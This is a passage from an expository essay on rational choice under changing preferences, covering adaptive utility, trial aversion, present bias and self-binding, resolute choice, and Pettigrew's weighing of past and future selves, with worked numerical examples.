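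One of his examples is a patient who has to choose a treatment. She scores each result from 0 to 1 for speed of recovery (t) and for mildness of side effects (s). She may care only about recovery, with utility t, or equally about both, with utility (s + t)/2. On a common scale, the best result is worth 1 and the worst 0 if she cares only about recovery. She judges that they are worth 0.7 and 0.2 if she cares equally about both, so the second utility function becomes 0.2 + 0.5 × (s + t)/2.

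Rescaling the utility functions can change her decision. Suppose the two tastes are equally likely, treatment A scores 0.8 for recovery and 0.2 for side effects, and treatment B scores 0.6 and 0.9. With the original functions, A has an adaptive utility of 0.65 and B has 0.675. With the rescaled functions, A has 0.625 and B has about 0.59, so she should choose A instead of B.

These questions are strange because people can't choose their tastes, so nobody will ever face such a gamble. Houlding accepts this, and also admits that someone who could answer the question for every combination would already know her preferences over all of them, which would remove a major reason for using the theory. He suggests describing the candidates in familiar terms, such as saying that bananas might turn out to be as good as her favourite food. That may work for fruit, but it helps less when someone's possible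 tastes are unlike any she has had. Anyone who wants to add up the utilities of a person's past and future selves faces a similar problem.

### An investor who is unsure of her own risk aversion

The unknown taste can also be an attitude to risk. Take again the investor who can stake her last £500 on a 40% chance of £200,000. She should buy in if her Arrow–Pratt measure is 0.001 at every level of wealth, but keep her money if it is 1/(x + 1) at wealth x, which falls as she gets richer. Suppose she gives the first measure a 20% chance of being hers and the second an 80% chance.

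Houlding assumes that £200,000 would be equally good for her in both cases, and so would £0, so he sets these at 1 and 0 on both curves. The two candidates are then

u(x | constant) = 1 − e^(−0.001x)

u(x | falling) = ln(1 + x) / ln(200,001)

Keeping £500 has a utility of about 0.39 on the first curve and 0.51 on the second, so its adaptive utility is 0.2 × 0.39 + 0.8 × 0.51, or about 0.49. Investing has a utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 on both curves, so she should keep the money. (Houlding's text swaps the two figures and so recommends investing.) Her certainty equivalent for the venture is about £235.

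She should invest only if she is at least 94% sure that her risk aversion is constant. The threshold is so high because she would lose about 0.11 in utility by investing if her risk aversion is falling, but less than 0.01 by keeping the money if it is constant. This difference also makes the advice robust to the choice of scale. We would have to stretch the first curve to about 67 times its present height relative to the second to reverse the advice.

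### Trial aversion

Some people avoid unfamiliar things even when they know exactly what they will get. A shopper who buys her first banana takes no risk in the ordinary sense, because she is certain to receive a banana, but she doesn't know how much she will like it. In *Adaptive utility and trial aversion*, Houlding and Coolen (2011) use "trial aversion" to mean a reluctance to choose options whose utility is highly uncertain.

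In Houlding's formal definition, θ is a number and the agent is trial averse about an outcome r if

u(r | E[θ]) > E[u(r | θ)]

This means that r would be worth more to her if she were certain to have her average taste than it is while she is unsure of her taste. She is trial seeking if the inequality is reversed and trial neutral if the two sides are equal. In his example, θ has three equally likely values. An apple is always worth 1. The shopper prefers the apple if θ is 1, is indifferent if it is 2 and prefers the banana if it is 3. The table shows what a banana is worth to three shoppers.

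| Shopper | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 | Adaptive utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial neutral | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trial seeking | −3.7 | 1 | 13.7 | 3.7 |
| Trial averse | 0.31 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.90 |

For a single lunch, the trial-averse shopper should buy the apple. With two lunches, she should start with the banana if one banana is enough to reveal her taste, although this raises her expected total only slightly, from 2 for two apples to about 2.04.

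Risk aversion depends on how utility curves as the outcome varies with taste held fixed, whereas trial aversion depends on how it curves as taste varies with the outcome held fixed. Houlding measures trial aversion with the Arrow–Pratt formula, taking derivatives with respect to θ instead of money. A person can be both risk averse and trial seeking. For example, she might insure her house but always order unfamiliar dishes. Houlding speculates that people become more trial averse with age.

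A weakness of this definition is that the numbers for θ may be arbitrary labels, whereas risk aversion is defined over money, which has units such as pounds. If we relabel the third shopper's tastes 0.31, 1 and 1.41, the banana's utility equals its label and she becomes trial neutral, although her preferences have not changed. Trial aversion is therefore a definite property of a person only when θ measures something with its own units, such as how sweet she likes her food.

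### What detergent buyers seem to learn

The best-known test of these ideas is Erdem and Keane's *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (1996), which analysed Nielsen scanner data on laundry detergent purchases. According to Houlding, the data covered 3,000 households over three years. In the model, consumers are unsure of each brand's quality and learn about it from using the brand and from advertisements.

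Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), in *Learning Models*, explain how the learning works. A consumer starts with an estimate of the brand's quality and a variance that represents her uncertainty. Each wash gives her a noisy signal, because even a good detergent fails on some stains. She then moves her estimate part of the way towards the signal:

new estimate = old estimate + [σ² / (σ² + τ²)] × (signal − old estimate)

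where σ² is the variance of her belief and τ² is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, an estimate of 6 and a signal of 8 give a new estimate of 7. Her uncertainty falls with every wash, so a second signal of 8 moves the estimate only to about 7.3.

A consumer might pay extra for an unfamiliar brand because trying it gives her information she can use later. But if she is risk averse about quality, she might pay extra for a familiar one instead. Erdem and Keane estimated that consumers were risk averse about quality, and that this discouraged them from buying unfamiliar brands. Houlding would call this reluctance trial aversion.

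The learning model fitted the data very well compared with more flexible formulas that had no theory behind them, and it predicted purchases outside the sample better. Erdem and Keane also compared a version in which consumers plan ahead with one in which they buy whichever brand seems best at the time. The version with planning had a statistically significant advantage, but both led to similar estimates and similar advice for marketers. The data are therefore better evidence that people learn from experience than that they deliberately experiment, as the shopper with two lunches should.

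It is also unclear whether detergent buyers are learning about their tastes. Houlding points out that buyers in Erdem and Keane's model are uncertain about the product. Someone can know exactly how much she values clean clothes without knowing how well a brand cleans them, and standard theory already covers that case. Osborne (2007), in *Consumer Learning, Switching Costs, and Heterogeneity*, comes closer to adaptive utility. He found that consumers had very similar expectations of three new detergents before trying them, but differed widely in how much they liked them afterwards. What they learned was therefore partly personal, though it may have depended on their laundry as much as on their tastes.

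Repeat purchases can have causes other than learning. Osborne found that both learning and the cost of switching brands mattered. *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2010) found that purchases of margarine and orange juice fitted brand loyalty but not learning.

### Long calculations, fashions and foreseeable changes

Houlding considers computation the greatest obstacle to using the theory. Backward induction has to cover every history the agent might have by each decision, including what she has learned about her tastes. In one of his examples, a manufacturer makes three decisions about whether to repair two faults in a new system. Between decisions, each fault can cause up to three failures, and the manufacturer may find each failure severe or mild. Each fault therefore has 10 possible records between one decision and the next, and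 the pair has 100. If the manufacturer repairs nothing, there are 10,000 possible histories by the third decision, and a fourth decision would raise the number to a million.

Some problems can be simplified. In the detergent model, for example, the timing of past washes doesn't matter, so a consumer can replace her history with a current estimate and a count of washes for each brand. Houlding also finds a family of polynomial utility functions whose expectations have exact formulas if all the uncertainty is normally distributed. Logarithmic and exponential functions, which economists often use for money, are not in this family, so they require approximations. The agent must also list her possible utility functions and give each a probability, and Houlding knows of no established method for doing this.

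Computation limits where people can use the theory, and other cases raise doubts about whether it correctly describes how preferences change. Cyert and DeGroot thought the theory could explain the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that fits no single utility function. Houlding replies that it could explain the paradox only if people learned about their tastes just from seeing which gambles were on offer. Cyert and DeGroot also cited fads as evidence that consumers revise their beliefs about what they like, but Houlding thinks fashions more probably reflect real changes in utility. Preferences should eventually settle as people learn, since each new experience tells a person less than the one before. Learning is therefore hard to accept as the reason someone gives up wide trousers, wears narrow ones for ten years and then returns to wide ones.

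Foreseeable changes are an even clearer problem for this view. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect her estimate of a utility to fall on average, because if she expected that, she should lower it now. The shopper knows that her estimate for bananas will probably fall from 0.8 to 0 when she tries one, but it may also rise to 2, and the average is still 0.8. Erik, by contrast, expects to enjoy roller coasters less at ninety than he does now. He doesn't think he is overestimating his present enjoyment, so he must be predicting a change in himself.

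## The view that utilities change and the agent should plan for it

A person who foresees a change like Erik's can allow for it when she plans. The economic study of such planning began with Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz asked whether someone free to reconsider a plan will keep to it, even if her circumstances turn out as she expected, and answered that she generally won't. She will keep making plans and breaking them unless she realises this, in which case she can either remove some of her later options or choose the best plan that she will actually follow. Robert Pollak corrected part of Strotz's mathematics in 1968, and in 1976 Peter Hammond asked when an agent whose tastes change can still make coherent choices.

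On this view, the person's utility function really changes over time. She has to decide what to do today, given her current function and a forecast of her later ones.

### The potential addict

Hammond's example is a potential addict. Today she can try a drug or refuse it, and if she tries it, she will later choose whether to stop or continue. Trying the drug will change her preferences. Suppose the utilities are as follows.

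| Outcome | Utility today | Utility after trying |
|---|---|---|
| Try once and stop | 10 | 5 |
| Never try | 6 | 2 |
| Try and continue | 0 | 10 |

What happens depends on what kind of agent she is:

- **Naive.** She assumes that today's utilities will last, so she tries the drug and plans to stop. Afterwards she prefers to continue, and she ends up with the outcome that today she values at 0. To choose in this way, she needs to know only her present preferences.
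- **Sophisticated.** She predicts that she would continue. Trying the drug is therefore worth 0 to her and refusing it is worth 6, so she refuses. She needs an accurate forecast of her later preferences, but no willpower.
- **Self-binding.** Before trying the drug, she makes it impossible to get any more. She ends up with 10 less the cost of doing this, so binding herself is worthwhile if it costs less than 4. She needs the same forecast, and also a device that she can't undo later.
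- **Resolute.** She tries the drug and then stops because that was her plan, although by then she would rather continue. She gets the full 10. She must be able to act against her later preference, and she must know today that she can.

A resolute agent who overestimates her willpower gets 0, like the naive one. If she thinks she will stop with probability p, trying the drug is worth 10p, so she should try it only if p is above 0.6. If she could also bind herself at a loss of 1, she should rely on her willpower only if p is above 0.9.

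Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives an everyday case with the same order of preferences. At 1pm, someone wants to spend five minutes on social media, but he knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty. If he is sophisticated, he won't log on. If he can first install an app that logs him off after five minutes, he gets his five minutes, less the cost of the app. Pettigrew calls both solutions partial, because neither explains how the person could rationally get what he most wants at 1pm, which is five minutes without paying for the app.

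Another oddity is that the sophisticated agent refuses the drug when she could continue taking it, but would try it and stop if continuing were impossible. Removing an option she was never going to choose therefore changes her choice, and no fixed ranking of the three outcomes can explain both decisions.

### Why plans break when the present counts extra

In Strotz's own problem, the person's taste for goods need not change at all. Only the date changes. At date τ she evaluates a plan by

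Σ λ(t − τ) × u(c_t)

where c_t is what she consumes at date t, u is its utility at the time and λ is a weight that depends on how far away t is. (Strotz used an integral, but the argument is the same.) Strotz distinguishes this kind of weight from one that depends on the calendar. Someone might care more about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday. That gives her no reason to change her plans as the day approaches, but caring more about it because it is close does.

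At date 0, the agent weights date t + 1 by λ(t + 1)/λ(t) relative to date t. A day later, both dates are one day closer, so the ratio is λ(t)/λ(t − 1). She is sure to keep to her plans only if these ratios all equal a constant k, so the discount function must be exponential, with λ(t) = k^t.

Strotz doubted that people naturally discount in this way. He thought most people give extra weight to satisfactions in the near future, and that upbringing teaches some to plan consistently anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that people and other animals often prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one when both are far off, but switch to the smaller one when it is near.

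A simple form of present bias gives the current month a weight of 1 and every later month a weight of 1/2. Suppose someone with these weights has £1,200 to spend over three months, earns no interest and gets a utility of ln c from spending £c in a month. With logarithmic utility, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights. In the first month the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so she spends £600 and plans to spend £300 in each of the other two. In the second month, she has £600 left and the weights are 1 and 1/2, so she spends £400 and leaves only £200. She has learned nothing new, and her taste for what money buys is the same, but she no longer wants to divide the £600 equally. (An agent's attitude to risk can also make her abandon a plan, as when a trader who meant to sell after a loss holds on.)

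A sophisticated spender knows in the first month that she will later spend two thirds of whatever she has left. Surprisingly, she too spends £600, £400 and £200. If she saves £R, the two later months are worth

½ ln(2R/3) + ½ ln(R/3) = ln R − 0.75

to her in the first month. The naive spender expects to divide R equally, so she values the same months at ln R − 0.69. The two formulas differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect how much to save. Pollak found that naive and sophisticated savers always behave alike if their utility is logarithmic. If the utility curve bends more sharply than the logarithm, the sophisticated saver puts aside more than the naive one, to make up for what she will overspend. If it bends less sharply, she saves less, because her savings will do her less good.

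This makes it hard to tell naive and sophisticated planners apart by watching them. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which naive and sophisticated plans coincide and a single, unchanging utility function can also represent them. In the spending example, one such function is 3 ln c₁ + 2 ln c₂ + ln c₃, where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are spending in months 1, 2 and 3. Someone who always had this utility function would also spend £600, £400 and £200, and would never depart from her plan.

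An offer to bind the spender would reveal more. In the first month, the sophisticated spender would give up about £35 of her £1,200 for a guarantee that she will divide the rest of her money equally between the last two months. The other two would pay nothing, the naive one because she expects to divide it equally anyway, and the one with the unchanging function because she doesn't want an equal division.

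Strotz believed that a person who can't bind herself should discount exponentially, using her present rate of discounting for every period. In the example, she would halve the weight for each month of delay, giving weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 and spending of about £686, £343 and £171. She would keep to this plan, but in the first month she would prefer £600, £400 and £200. Strotz derived his rule for continuous time and noted that a version with separate periods would be more complicated. Pollak showed that the rule is not generally correct in continuous time either.

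### Evidence of self-binding, and when to allow it

Strotz's evidence that people bind themselves is mostly anecdotal. He mentions insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs, which people joined despite low returns, and says he chose to receive his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. Convenience might explain some of these choices. He also attributes overspending after payday among poor Americans to a failure to plan, whereas the writers he cites attribute it to anxiety about low and irregular incomes. The spending alone does not establish either explanation.

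If people bind themselves, the timing matters. A month before the £1,200 arrives, all three months of spending are still in the future and the spender gives them the same weight, so she would choose £400 for each. Once the first month begins, she would choose to bind herself to £600, £300 and £300. Strotz trusted people to divide resources between dates that are all some way off, and would let them bind themselves if the commitment started a couple of years later. He was more worried about commitments that buy something now at a later cost, such as debts. By that standard, we should help her carry out the equal plan rather than the one she makes once she has the money. But Strotz did not claim to have proved that the earlier self is right, and he called the ethical questions "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

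Foresight does not always improve the result. Suppose a bottle of wine will be worth 4 to someone if she opens it this year, 7 next year and 12 the year after, and she gives later years half the weight of the present one. If she is naive, she waits for the 12, which is worth 6 to her now. But next year the 7 is immediate and the 12 still counts as 6, so she opens the bottle then. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would open it next year. That is worth only 3.5 to her now, so she opens it immediately and gets 4. A year earlier, when all three dates were in the future, she would have preferred the naive agent's 7 to the sophisticated agent's 4.

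Benkert, Matysková and Starkov (2025), in *Strategic Attribute Learning*, also find that naivety can be an advantage. In their model, a person decides what to investigate and later acts on the results, perhaps with different preferences. They also study the case where one person investigates and another acts. The investigator may then choose to find out nothing if they expect the other person to react too strongly to any new information.

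### Plans that last for decades

Someone choosing whether to log on to social media can predict quite well what she will want five minutes later. Predicting preferences is much harder for governments and firms that plan decades ahead. Witsenhausen (1974), in *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, uses the example of American energy policy, which people judged by different criteria in 1973 than in 1953 because they cared more about the environment. Nobody in 1953 could have predicted the size of this change, but Witsenhausen thinks planners should have seen that some change was possible.

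He suspects that planners usually follow a procedure he calls assumed permanence. At each date, they work out the best plan on the assumption that their present preferences will last, and carry out its first step. At the next date, they start again with whatever preferences they have by then. They behave like the naive agent, even if they know that their preferences may change. They don't need a model of how opinion evolves, but they may make commitments that are hard to reverse.

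Suppose a committee can build a power station that it values at 10, or a more adaptable one that it values at 9. If public concern about pollution grows, the committee will come to value the first station at only 2, but it will be able to convert the second into something it values at 8. If the committee assumes its preferences won't change, it builds the first. But if concern will grow with probability q, the first station has an expected value of 10 − 8q by the committee's later preferences, and the second has 9 − q. The second is better if q is more than 1/7, or about 14%.

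Under what Witsenhausen calls the hindsight criterion, the planner maximises the expected value of the plan as judged by the preferences that will hold at the end. He also suggests looking ahead for a shorter time, perhaps until the next election. If the planner does not look ahead at all, the criterion reduces to assumed permanence.

The hindsight criterion requires a common scale for the opinions the committee might come to hold, just as adaptive utility requires one for candidate tastes. Witsenhausen rejects simply adding up the evaluations from every date, because the total would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale for each one. Averaging over possible final opinions has the same problem.

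The criterion also assumes that later preferences are better ones. Witsenhausen says that it makes sense if the committee is trying to do the right thing and grows wiser with experience, but he admits that this is optimistic. The assumption may be reasonable for a committee that learns more about pollution, but it is much less reasonable for the potential addict. If she tries the drug and continues, she will come to value that outcome at 10. If she never tries it, she will keep her present preferences and value that outcome at 6. If these numbers are on the same scale, then according to the hindsight criterion, she should become an addict.

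### Models of how taste evolves

To do better than assuming her preferences are permanent, an agent needs a model of how they might change. Houlding describes two such models. The first, from White's *Sequential Decision Making under Uncertain Future Preferences* (1984), applies when the agent knows the results of her choices but not how she will later weigh their different features. The weights can change to maximize her utility, to minimize it, or at random.

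Suppose a worker must choose one of two contracts for next year. The first scores 9 for pay and 2 for free time, and the second scores 5 for both. By next year, the weight she gives to pay will be either 0.3 or 0.7, and free time will get the rest. The first contract will then be worth 4.1 or 6.9 to her, and the second will be worth 5 either way. If she is optimistic about her future taste, she takes the first contract, and if she is pessimistic, she takes the second. Neither rule requires her to assign probabilities to her future tastes. If the weight will change at random, she does need probabilities, and she should take the first contract if the chance of the higher weight is above about 32%.

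In the other model, Meyer's, the agent's utility depends on a parameter that changes at random over time, with known probabilities and regardless of her past rewards. Meyer lets past rewards affect utility separately. The parameter could therefore represent a taste that drifts with age or fashion, while the record of past rewards could represent a taste that a drug has altered.

Even a perfect model of this kind does not settle whether to judge the results by the agent's present or future preferences. Suppose the traveller thinks that her utility for Bangkok will fall from 0.7 to 0.4 by June with probability p, and will otherwise stay the same. Her voucher lets her choose in June between Bangkok and a raffle worth 0.5. By her January preferences, the voucher is worth 0.7(1 − p) + 0.5p, or 0.7 − 0.2p, so she should buy the fixed ticket, worth 0.65 after the fee, if p is above 1/4. By her June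 preferences, the voucher is better in both cases. It gives her 0.7 instead of 0.65 if her taste stays the same, and 0.5 instead of 0.35 if it falls. When p is above 1/4, the two calculations therefore give different advice, although they use the same forecast.

### Keeping options open and closing them off

The same disagreement explains why uncertainty about future tastes can make people want more options, while the prospect of temptation makes them want fewer. The desire for more options is the preference for flexibility that Kreps analysed. As Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, summarises it, a person who is unsure of her future tastes likes a larger menu at least as much as a smaller one that it contains. In Kreps's analysis, the value of a menu A is

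U(A) = Σ P(s) × [ max over a in A of u(a, s) ]

where s is a taste she might have when she comes to choose, P(s) is its probability and u(a, s) is what option a would then be worth. Adding an option to the menu can raise the maximum for some tastes and can never lower it.

Suppose someone is booking a restaurant for tonight and thinks she is equally likely to want fish or steak. The dish she wants will be worth 6 to her and the other 2. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and so is one that serves only steak. One that serves both is worth 6.

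Kreps showed that a complete and transitive ranking of menus has this form if it meets two conditions. First, a menu must be at least as good as any menu it contains. Second, if adding a dish doesn't improve a menu, adding it must not improve any larger menu that contains the first one.

Sadowski points out that we can't use such a ranking to separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about them. In the example, we could lower the probability of wanting fish from 1/2 to 1/4 and double all the utilities that go with that taste, then raise the probability of wanting steak from 1/2 to 3/4 and multiply the utilities that go with that taste by 2/3. Every menu would keep its value. Sadowski separates tastes from beliefs by looking at how the person's choices among menus vary with the information she has.

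The potential addict violates Kreps's first condition. Once she has decided to try the drug, a menu with only "stop" is worth 10 to her, and a menu with both "stop" and "continue" is worth 0. In Kreps's formula, a person's later taste determines both what she chooses and how good that choice is, so she is happy in advance with whatever she will choose. The potential addict will also choose by her later taste, but she judges the result by her current one.

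Both considerations can apply to the same option. Suppose a patient leaving hospital can take home a second course of addictive painkillers. With probability r she will still be in real pain, and by her present preferences using the drugs would then be worth 8 and going without would be worth 2. Otherwise she will only crave them, and using them would be worth 0 and going without 10. She expects to use them in either case if she has them. Her expected utility is therefore 8r if she takes them home and 2r + 10(1 − r), or 10 − 8r, if she doesn't. She should refuse them unless r is above 0.625.

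She would do better still if a doctor could check whether she was in pain before supplying the drugs. Her expected utility would then be 8r + 10(1 − r), or 10 − 2r, before any cost. If r is 0.3, this comes to 9.4, compared with 2.4 if she takes the drugs home and 7.6 if she refuses them. Some real devices work similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a retirement scheme that takes money from a worker's pay automatically and requires a month's notice to leave. The worker can still leave if her circumstances change, but not on impulse.

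Strotz thought that people don't bind themselves more often because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have. This uncertainty also leads them to give things up to keep their options open. Witsenhausen similarly observes that planners may reject the plan that looks best by their present preferences in favour of one that is easier to adjust.

It is harder to explain why people close off their own options if utility never changes. Yuengert objects that models of addiction in the tradition of Stigler and Becker don't account for addicts who deliberately restrict their options. A defender of fixed tastes could reply, as for Ulysses, that the addict is sparing herself a struggle.

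### The case for resolute choice

Binding oneself involves some loss, and the sophisticated agent has to settle for 6. Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can often avoid both losses by being resolute, which means making a plan and sticking to it. In his comparison, being resolute gives the potential addict a better result than being sophisticated, by her preferences both before and after trying the drug. Today, she prefers trying it once and stopping to never trying it, by 10 to 6. After trying it, she still has this preference, by 5 to 2.

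Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, objects that this gives the later self no reason to comply. Once the addict has tried the drug, never having tried it is no longer an option, so she must choose between stopping, worth 5, and continuing, worth 10. She has already gained from the earlier decision and would lose by doing her part. Gold makes the related point that in standard decision theory, earlier selves can influence later ones but a person has no rational way to exert willpower. To remedy this, Gold lets the later self think as a member of a team made up of all the person's selves.

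McClennen had an answer to why the later self should comply. According to Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, he thought the earlier self partly controls the later one, since the earlier decision produces a rule that guides later choices and shapes later preferences. The later self would also lose something by breaking the rule, such as the benefits of being able to plan. But suppose the addict would lose more than 5 in this way if she continued. After trying the drug, she would then prefer to stop, and a sophisticated agent who foresaw this would also try it and stop. Such losses can explain why people keep resolutions, but they don't show that people should ever act against their preferences.

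McClennen treats a person's earlier and later selves as partners who both benefit from cooperating. Thoma compares them to two farmers. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbour has finished harvesting her field in the hope of getting help in return. Helping the neighbour might be kind, but the farmer's own goals don't require it. If the selves are instead one agent who has changed her mind, she is like a farmer who promised to help a neighbour who no longer wants help, so nobody still wants her to keep the promise.

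David Gauthier defended resolutions by a different test. When the time comes to act, the agent should ask whether she will do better by keeping her resolution than she would have done if she had never made one. The addict does better by keeping hers, by 5 to 2, so she should stop. Gauthier justifies the test by arguing that an agent who always follows it does better than one who chooses what she prefers at each moment. Thoma replies that the tempted agent also judges ways of deciding by her new preferences, and by those preferences the best way is one that lets her continue. Even if she wants to resist similar temptations in future, she would do better by resisting all of them except this one.

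A person can also keep resolutions too strictly. Pettigrew points out that if a person could adopt a plan for her whole life, a strict rule of resolute choice would make her follow it forever, however much her values changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another case that many people find hard to accept, Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. Gauthier and McClennen think you should form the intention and then drink the toxin, although by then drinking it can only make you ill.

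Michael Bratman proposes a more limited rule, that we should usually keep to a plan if we would regret abandoning it once it was over. This works well for someone who stays on social media for thirty minutes, because she will soon wish she had stayed for five. It helps the potential addict less if the drug permanently changes her preferences, since she may never regret continuing.

Thoma concludes that the main arguments for resolute choice are mostly either unsuccessful or unnecessary. If what a person really cares about changes when she is tempted, she has no reason to serve her old concerns. If it stays the same and her momentary preference fails to reflect it, she should resist simply because resisting serves what she cares about. Thoma allows one exception, for cases where a person's deeper concerns fit two different rankings equally well. The person then has a reason to stick to one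 ranking, to avoid ending up with something worse on both.

Thoma prefers to see temptation as a temporary failure to reflect what the person really cares about, but she accepts that the later preference is sometimes the better guide. In an example she takes from Chrisoula Andreou, a woman decides before giving birth not to have an epidural, then asks for one during labour. The woman's earlier decision was well informed, but what she wants during labour may more accurately reflect what matters to her. If so, it would be a mistake for her to stick to the plan, or to have arranged in advance for the doctors to refuse her.

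## The view that past, present and future utilities should be weighed together

The case of the woman in labour suggests that a rule of always following a person's earlier preference, or always her later one, will sometimes give bad advice. Pettigrew proposes counting both. His Aggregate Utility Solution treats a person as a group of her selves at different times, with her present self deciding for the whole group. In a later summary, he adds that the present self will soon hand this power to its successor and has something like a moral duty to take the other selves' values into account.

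The person should choose the option a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ P(s) × [ α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s) ]

Here P(s) is the probability she now gives to state s if she chooses a, Uᵢ(s) is what the result is worth to her self at time i, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights in each state add up to 1. A state has to specify both what she will come to value and what will happen around her.

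### Aneri's choice

Aneri, who is choosing between the police and conservation, shows how the rule works. Suppose conservation work is worth 8 on her present values and would leave those values as they are. Police work is worth 4 on her present values, but 9 on the values the job would give her. If her future self gets a weight of w, police work is worth

4(1 − w) + 9w = 4 + 5w

Conservation is worth 8 whatever the weights, because all her selves in that career value it at 8. She should join the police only if w is more than 0.8. With equal weights, police work is worth only 6.5.

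Pettigrew's own figures are more favorable to police work. He makes conservation worth 5, and police work worth 3 now and 10 later, so police work matches conservation when the future self gets only 2/7 of the weight. He rejects giving all the weight to the present self, because Aneri could then never choose to outgrow her values unless those values recommended it. He also rejects giving it all to the future self, because that would again make drastic changes of values too easy to justify.

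Sarah Moss suggested to Pettigrew that a person's present utilities may already include whatever concern she has for her other selves, in which case their utilities would not need to be added separately. He replies by distinguishing the values a person has at a time, which he calls local, from the values she should use to decide. The utility of 4 that Aneri assigns to police work must therefore leave out any sympathy for the officer she might become, or the average will count it twice.

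### Two rivals

Some people have higher-order preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. According to one rival theory, people like Giang should follow their higher-order preferences, so he should spend more time with Gail.

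Pettigrew agrees about Giang but doubts that the theory works in general, because higher-order preferences can change too. Aneri may now be glad that she values making her own decisions, and later be just as glad that she values conformity. We would then need a third level to choose between the second-level preferences, and perhaps a fourth. It is also unclear why the higher level should take priority. Someone who enjoys reality television but wishes he preferred Handel could learn to like Handel, or he could give up the wish.

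According to the other rival view, there is one true utility function, and what a person values is her best estimate of it. This resembles adaptive utility, except that the unknown quantity is objective value instead of the person's own taste. For example, Effie is twenty and thinking of joining the army. She believes that a soldier's life is equally likely to have an objective value of 9 or 1, and that a civilian's has a value of 5, so she is indifferent. By thirty she will be 90% sure of one of the two figures for soldiering, so her estimate of its value will be either 8.2 or 1.8. She now thinks these equally likely, and their average is 5, so her present estimate already takes account of both possible future selves.

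On this view, a person who can foresee how her opinion will change should treat the later opinion as evidence. She should give it more weight if she will be better informed by then, and none if she will be irrational. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms, and expects to be sure in ten minutes that he is floating in space, has no reason to believe it now.

Pettigrew accepts this reasoning for beliefs, which is why his formula uses only the present self's probabilities. All of a person's selves want true beliefs, so none of them can complain if she makes the best use of the evidence. But he doesn't think values have a common target. For that, there would have to be an objective fact about exactly how much better it is to study physics than to play in a band. He finds such facts very implausible, though a reader who believes in them doesn't need his weights.

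### Why average utilities instead of rankings

A simpler approach would let each self rank the options and then combine the rankings, as in an election. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of doing this can meet three modest conditions: that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, that no member dictates the result, and that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. Pettigrew isn't greatly troubled by this, because he thinks a method for combining the rankings of a person's selves need not meet the third condition.

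His main objection is that rankings leave out how strongly each self prefers one option to another. Aneri's present self ranks conservation first and her police self ranks the police first. These rankings would be the same whether police work were worth 9 or 900 to her police self. The table adapts another of his examples to two people with three selves each.

| | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3 | Average |
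|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person, option A | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| First person, option B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second person, option A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Second person, option B | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

In both cases, the first and third selves prefer A and the second prefers B. Any method that uses only rankings must give both people the same advice, but A has the higher average for the first person and B has the higher average for the second.

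Averaging each self's expected utilities would preserve this information, but it would mix values with beliefs. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, are choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant, and don't know which of two pairs of dishes the restaurants are serving tonight. With the first pair, Italian is worth 3 and Thai 10 to Ann, while Italian is worth 4 and Thai 3 to Bob. With the second pair, Italian is worth 2 and Thai 1 to Ann, while Italian is worth 1 and Thai 2 to Bob. Ann is 90% sure of the second pair, and Bob is 90% sure of the first. Both therefore expect to do better at the Italian restaurant, which has an expected utility of 2.1 for Ann, against 1.9 for the Thai, and 3.7 for Bob, against 2.9.

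But if we average the friends' beliefs and utilities separately, Thai wins by 4 to 2.5. Pettigrew prefers this answer, since the friends agreed on Italian only because they held opposite beliefs about the menus. His general rule is to combine the beliefs and utilities behind people's preferences, rather than the preferences themselves.

Pettigrew favours a weighted average over other ways of combining utilities because he thinks a compromise should be no further than necessary from anyone's view. If two selves value something at 4 and 9, a compromise of 10 is needlessly far from both. With several outcomes, we can treat each self's list of utilities as a point in space. If a proposed compromise is not a weighted average of these points, some other point is closer to all of them. The argument relies on measuring closeness by ordinary straight-line distance, which he defends at length. It gives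 no reason to choose one set of weights over another.

### Putting Aneri's selves on one scale

Adding a constant to the utilities of Aneri's police self can change which career she should choose, because that self will exist only if she joins the police. The shopper's choice, by contrast, was unaffected by adding a constant to the utilities for one of her possible tastes for bananas. With equal weights, adding 10 to all of the police self's utilities raises police work from 6.5 to 11.5, while conservation stays at 8. The selves' utility scales must therefore share a zero as well as a unit.

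Pettigrew considers several ways to compare utilities between selves. We could set every self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. But then a man who imagined ever more horrible tortures would raise his utility for a lemon ice cream, because the bottom of his scale would be lower. John Harsanyi suggested asking a person to imagine being each of the people concerned and to rank their situations. Aneri would have to compare being herself now in one job with being her later self in another. This may be hardest in the most important cases, such as becoming a parent.

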